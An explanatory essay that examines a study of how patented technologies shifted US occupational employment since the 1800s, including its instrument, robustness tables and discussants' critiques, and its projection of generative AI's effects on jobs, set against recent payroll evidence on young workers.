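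*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, by Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel (2022), instead allows the shares to be related to other causes, provided there are many shifts and they are as good as random. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues assume about earlier breakthroughs. But when the shares do not add up to the same total for everyone, the researcher must also control for that total. In the two-century study, the totals differ widely because manual tasks match many more patents than interpersonal tasks do. The main regressions do not control for these totals, so the instrument still partly compares jobs that generally resemble patents with jobs that do not.

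In his slides on the paper by Liu and colleagues, Kerr asked them to keep examining whether the instrument works only through exposure, and to run leave-out tests. One test would drop a technology class, such as computing, to see whether the result holds. Another would add the missing control for the total. Until Liu and colleagues report tests like these, the instrument makes a causal reading more plausible but does not establish it.

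### Which results hold up

Other checks bear more directly on slow trends. The table gives the estimated change in employment growth, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure, with concentration held constant:

| Version of the two-century regression | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −13.2 | −21.0 |
| With the instrument | −13.5 | −23.8 |
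| Controlling for the previous decade's growth | −11.6 | −21.9 |
| Weighting occupations by employment | −11.1 | −21.6 |
| Within the same industry and decade, after 1910 | −8.4 | −15.3 |
| Controlling for manual and cognitive task shares | −7.1 | −5.6 (not significant) |
| 1850–1920 only | −8.8 | +2.6 (not significant) |

Weighting by employment changes the result little, so it does not depend on very small occupations. The result also holds for men alone after 1910, so women's entry into paid work cannot explain it. Moving the similarity cutoff from the 95th percentile to the 90th or 99th gives nearly the same estimates.

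The comparison within industries addresses one rival explanation, the long decline of manufacturing. Its estimates are smaller but still substantial and clearly different from zero. Some of the reduction may come from the shorter sample.

Controlling for task shares reduces the estimates more. Liu and colleagues write that the coefficients on mean exposure "shrink modestly" and remain significant. In their table, the ten-year estimate falls by nearly half but remains significant, while the twenty-year estimate falls by almost three-quarters and is no longer significant. Much of the long-run result therefore comes from the difference between manual and other work, and anything else that reduced demand for manual work could have contributed to it. The control may also remove part of technology's effect, since technology could itself be the reason manual work declined. The ten-year estimate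 with these controls, about −7, is a more cautious guide to the effect of exposure among occupations with a similar mix of tasks. The instrument gives almost the same figure, −7.4, with the same controls.

The near-zero estimates for 1880–1920 are harder to interpret, because mechanization was rapid in those years and a measure of labor-saving technology might be expected to perform well. Papanikolaou and his coauthors suggest that railways opened new markets and raised demand for manufactured goods even as machines replaced some labor. They also note that the census often gave factory jobs different codes from the craft jobs they replaced, making it difficult to follow an occupation through mechanization. Either explanation could be right, but the study does not test them against each other.

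### When a whole industry grows

A technology that replaces some workers can create jobs for others in the same industry by making the industry's products cheaper. Liu and colleagues try to capture these spillovers with the growth in patents relevant to each industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure is associated with employment growth, across all of the industry's occupations, that is about 8 to 11 points higher over ten years and 17 to 20 points higher over twenty.

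The instrument for this part of the analysis predicts industry patenting only weakly at ten years in most specifications, with F-statistics as low as 3, and the estimated gain jumps to about 44 points. The authors call these estimates unreliable. At twenty years the instrument is stronger, and the estimates of 15 to 19 points are close to the ordinary ones.

Patterson questioned what even a reliable estimate would mean, because telephone patents cover both the automatic exchanges that replaced operators and the inventions that made telephone service better and more widely available. In the same period, amplifiers made coast-to-coast calls possible, new cables carried more calls at once, and improved circuits reduced echo. The estimate therefore shows that industries with faster patenting tend to add jobs, but not how many of those jobs come from automation. Patterson suggested separating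 the two kinds of patents.

She also objected that the regression gives every occupation in an industry the same spillover. Long-distance amplifiers may have increased demand for technicians without helping local operators, whom the exchange had made unnecessary. She thought allowing for such differences would make technology's role in polarizing employment look even larger. Papanikolaou agreed that the framework misses them and said he and his coauthors were exploring a model in which some occupations supply inputs to others.

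Assigning patents to industries can also introduce errors. In one example from the paper, a language model correctly identified agriculture as the user of a raisin harvester, but the text-matching step then linked the patent to the industry that makes agricultural machinery. Growth in that industry would be a poor guide to jobs in the vineyards where the machine replaced workers.

The worker-level study comes closer to isolating spillovers from task-related technology, because it averages workers' exposure across an industry instead of counting all relevant patents. Holding workers' own exposure constant, Kogan and colleagues find that higher average exposure in an industry is associated with higher productivity and earnings for its incumbent workers. This is evidence of spillovers, but it covers earnings in recent decades, so it cannot confirm the size of the employment gains in the longer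 study.

### Relative losses and total employment

The regressions compare occupations within a decade, so they cannot detect a change in total employment. A 13-point gap would appear if technology cut employment in exposed occupations by 13 percent and left the others unchanged, or if employment fell by 3 percent in exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the others.

Workers moving between occupations can also widen the gap. Suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and a new machine leads 10 people to move from the first to the second. Employment falls by 10 percent in the first and rises by 10 percent in the second, a gap of 20 percentage points, although nobody has left work.

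In the Brookings discussion, Adrien Auclert suggested estimating the total effect by adding assumptions about how labor supply responds to pay. David Romer proposed starting with the simple case in which firms can hire as many workers as they want at the going wage. Papanikolaou replied that the model could be extended this way, but that the data would provide little basis for choosing the assumptions. Jón Steinsson supported the decision to study only relative changes. He said that in the natural benchmark, higher pay encourages people to work more but also lets them afford more leisure, and the two effects cancel. Anyone claiming that technology changes total employment would, in his view, first have to explain why that benchmark fails.

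## Can past technologies predict the effects of generative AI?

Liu and colleagues also project how AI will shift demand between occupations over the next decade. They expect it to partly reverse the pattern of the past century by raising relative demand for occupations whose workers have less education, earn less and are more often men. They assumed which tasks AI can do, rather than matching AI patents with tasks, and used history mainly to estimate how readily capital replaces labor in those tasks.

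### How the projection works

The authors start from the current tasks in O\*NET. A language model classified each task as manual, interpersonal or cognitive, and estimated how long a typical worker needs to prepare for it. The authors treat manual and interpersonal tasks as unexposed to AI. For cognitive tasks, exposure depends on preparation:

| Preparation needed | Share of all O\*NET tasks | Exposure if the task is cognitive |
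|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 62.7% | Full |
| 1 to 5 years | 32.4% | Half |
| More than 5 years | 4.9% | None |

By the authors' count, this exposes about a third of all tasks.

They then assume that AI capital, meaning the technology that performs these tasks, becomes about 14 percent cheaper each year after adjusting for quality, as computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015. After ten years, it would cost about 78 percent less. For half-exposed tasks, they assume half the price shock.

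How far firms then replace people depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor within a task, which the authors put at 4.63. In their model, the amount of capital that firms use per unit of labor in a task is proportional to

(wage / price of capital)^4.63

If the wage stayed the same and AI capital became 14 percent cheaper each year, firms would roughly double the AI capital they use per unit of labor every year, because (1/0.86)^4.63 is about 2.

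The elasticity is the projection's main historical input. Liu and colleagues derived it by dividing the historical estimate for mean exposure by the square root of the estimate for concentration. In the model, that ratio depends on the elasticity but not on the size of past improvements in technology. The other elasticities come from earlier research, and the starting distribution of jobs comes from government data for 2024. AI patents affect the projection only through a small allowance for new products.

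The projection uses the concentration estimate, so Patterson's doubts about that estimate also apply to the projection. The figure of 4.63 also comes largely from manual tasks, which were much more exposed than others throughout the historical period. Before 1970, exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job growth. The authors interpret this as a sign that the elasticity for cognitive tasks was lower than the elasticity across tasks, which they set at 0.5 in the projection. Using 4.63 for AI therefore assumes that AI will affect cognitive work much as machines affected manual work. The job losses associated with cognitive exposure after 1960 make this assumption more plausible, but the authors did not use them to estimate a separate elasticity.

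The table shows the projected difference in employment growth between groups of occupations, in percent a year:

| Comparison | Main version | No new products | Other exposure measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most versus least educated | −0.65 | −0.71 | −1.21 |
| Managers versus middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −0.70 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional versus middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical versus middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.12 |
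| Most versus least female | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

Over ten years, the first row is a relative decline of about 6 percent in the main version and 11 percent with the other exposure measure. By comparison, the authors estimate that technology favored the most educated fifth of occupations by 1.1 percentage points a year between 1910 and 2020. But in the main version, occupations that need an average level of education are projected to shrink the most, so the losses do not rise steadily with education.

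The other exposure measure comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a person takes to do it. A tool that saves time may help a worker or replace one, so this measure has the same ambiguity as patent similarity. Liu and colleagues treat all exposure as replacement. All of their reported versions use the same 14 percent price decline and elasticity of 4.63, so the agreement between versions does little to test the assumptions that matter most.

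### Why AI patents cannot settle the question yet

Researchers cannot yet apply the worker-level measure to generative AI, because the measure's breakthrough score requires five years of later patents. If a patent was filed in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and granted after the median three years, its score would not be complete until 2031. Researchers would not know the ten-year effects on earnings until well after that.

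The main version of the two-century measure counts all patents, so it avoids this delay. It would still miss AI advances that cannot be patented, and it could not show whether the patented ones replace workers.

Older AI patents offer a partial check on the projection. In his comment, Kerr reproduced a chart by Michael Webb that compares patents with the tasks of occupations at each wage level. Exposure to robots was highest in the bottom half of the wage distribution, exposure to software in the middle, and exposure to AI near the 90th percentile. Kerr thought the projection closely matched this pattern. The chart supports the idea that AI affects better-paid work, but Webb's paper dates from 2020, before the current generation of language models.

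### Unforeseen uses, robots and new jobs

Kerr doubted that anyone can forecast the effects of a major technology from a list of tasks. He wrote that an observer in the mid-2000s might have guessed that smartphones would help with payments and navigation, but few would have guessed that ride-sharing would become their largest consequence for the workforce. Kerr would have bet on oDesk, later Upwork, which let companies hire people anywhere for digital office work. In fall 2025, Uber was worth $208 billion and Upwork $2.1 billion. Market value is a poor measure of effects on jobs, but the example shows how a combination of familiar tasks can create a new kind of business. Liu and colleagues grant that forecasting is inherently difficult, and their model cannot represent such combinations.

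His objection about robots bears more directly on the results. The projection favors jobs that consist mostly of manual work because it treats manual tasks as unexposed. But companies are investing heavily in robots and vehicles that use AI, and driving requires many non-routine decisions. If AI also makes robots much more capable, those manual jobs could lose their advantage. Kerr called this critique "somewhat unfair" because it goes beyond what the model was meant to cover, but wrote that "all bets are off" about which occupations would then face the greatest threat.

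He also described a warehouse in which machines do every task but one. The owner has an especially strong reason to automate that task too, because a warehouse without workers can have a different layout or location. In the authors' model, workers benefit from moving to the remaining tasks, and firms have no extra incentive to automate those tasks. The model may therefore overstate how much concentrated exposure protects workers.

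Katharine Abraham asked whether AI would require the same slow, costly investment as factory electrification. She noted that faster adoption could be more disruptive for workers. There is no direct answer about speed in the printed discussion. The projection can't be used to answer the question either, because it compares the economy before and after the price decline without modeling how workers move between jobs during the transition.

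Michèle Tertilt was surprised that the model predicts lower demand for women's labor, since many women work as teachers, nurses and childcare workers. She suspected that the model exaggerates the effect of automating small parts of these jobs because it lacks task weights. For example, if 3 of a nurse's 12 tasks are cognitive paperwork that takes up 5 percent of the day, equal weights would make paperwork a quarter of the job. Papanikolaou replied that the prediction comes from the many women in clerical and administrative work, most of which he and his coauthors expect AI to be able to do. The large projected decline for clerical and technical jobs is consistent with his explanation, but his reply does not show that the model treats nurses and teachers correctly.

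Tatyana Deryugina asked about occupations that do not exist yet, giving software engineers as an example of a job that technology created. The paper lists new tasks among its caveats because the task descriptions from language models are too crude to track them. In the discussion, Schmidt said that he and his coauthors could add new tasks to the model, but that it is hard to measure when they appear and who performs them. New tasks could change the projection's direction as well as its size, because they might go mainly to the educated workers who are projected to lose.

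The authors also caution that AI might complement labor, a view they call "perhaps highly speculative" and illustrate with workers who pay to download new skills into their brains. That example makes the possibility seem more remote than it is. The worker-level study found that demand for labor rose when technology resembled non-routine tasks, and an ordinary AI assistant could have a similar effect.

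### Are expert tasks safe?

The projection assumes that AI will not take over any cognitive task that needs more than five years of preparation. Tests on software work give some reason to doubt this. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates each system's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a professional would need. The estimates rest on 228 software tasks (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) excludes models from the trend if their horizon exceeds 16 hours, or two working days, which suggests that some models have horizons that long.

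These results do not translate directly into the projection's categories. A two-day task may require one year of preparation or ten, and someone still has to check the work of a system that fails half the time. But if AI can complete some professional tasks that take two days, assuming zero exposure for all of the most expert cognitive work is hard to justify. That assumption could still predict employment correctly if firms use AI to help experts rather than replace them.

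The assumption about the most expert tasks probably matters less than the one about the middle group. Only 4.9 percent of tasks need more than five years of preparation, while 32.4 percent need one to five years. The model counts the cognitive tasks in this middle group as half exposed. If AI can do most of them, the model would probably project larger losses for educated workers. The results with the other exposure measure suggest the same.

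### The prediction about young workers

Liu and colleagues expect AI to hurt younger workers less than older ones, to the extent that the young can learn new skills more cheaply or have more to gain from doing so. They cite their historical results by age. The table shows the change in employment growth over ten years, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure:

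| Group | Without controlling for concentration | Controlling for concentration |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants | −9.1 | −15.3 |
| Aged 16–25 at the start | −2.4 (not significant) | −14.6 |
| Aged 26–45 at the start | −6.7 | −12.4 |
| Aged 46–65 at the start | −11.4 | −17.3 |

The last three rows follow the same generation as it ages. The row for entrants compares the number of 16- to 25-year-olds in an occupation at the start and end of the decade, so it covers different people. Without the control for concentration, young people already in an exposed occupation lost little, but far fewer young people entered one. With the control, the differences by age are much smaller over ten years, although the oldest group does clearly worse over twenty.

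In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported an apparently opposite pattern for AI. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used US payroll records and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall.

The newest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Comparing this with the earlier figure of 13 percent overstates the change, because the earlier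 figure came from a regression that controlled for events at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors count how many people in an age group hold exposed jobs at each date, a measure closer to the historical figure for entrants than to the figures for people already employed. They also find that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and that young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave them. Both results are what one would expect from the historical estimates without the concentration control.

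The results for older workers are harder to reconcile. Historically, the oldest workers in exposed occupations lost the most, but in the payroll data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. One possible reason is that the payroll data cover less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, while the historical estimates cover at least ten. Another is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find some support for this, but the link between textbook knowledge and slower entry-level growth is no longer significant when they control for education.

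### Is AI responsible for the gap?

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a sample with more recent firms, the same control reduces the estimate from 19 to 6 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. This control may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at work that people learn in college.

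Critics also dispute when the decline began. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates its start to before the technology that supposedly caused it. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors acknowledge that exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic and then fell back. But they calculate that the boom had unwound by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and that the gap then widened by about 17 more points. Other critics blame higher interest rates, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. In their newest estimates, controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the decline almost unchanged.

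National surveys raise a more serious doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This is evidence against the idea that AI has already caused a general jobs crisis for graduates. Entry to exposed jobs could still have declined, because graduates who take other jobs are not unemployed.

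Evidence on firms that adopted AI supports the hiring explanation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found that junior hiring fell after 2023 at US companies using generative AI, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites declines among exposed young workers in Sweden and the United States, but still describes the evidence as contested.

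### Education and pay so far

The projection's main claim, that AI will favor less educated workers, has only weak support so far. In the payroll analysis of young workers, employment fell in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree and rose where fewer than 30 percent do. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Both differences fit the direction of the model's prediction, but the same doubts about causation apply.

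By contrast, an earlier analysis, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, found that unemployment rose less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed between 2022 and early 2025 (0.30 versus 0.94 percentage points). The most exposed workers were better educated and better paid. At the time, only about 9 percent of US businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services.

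The model also predicts that when lower demand reduces an occupation's relative employment by 1 percent, its relative pay will fall by about 2.4 percent, because it assumes a labor supply elasticity of 0.42. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find large differences in young workers' employment and little difference in base pay. Their data leave out bonuses and stock, and employers may be slow to cut wages, so pay could still adjust over the decade that the projection covers. But if AI caused the employment gap, the labor market has so far responded quite differently from the model's prediction.
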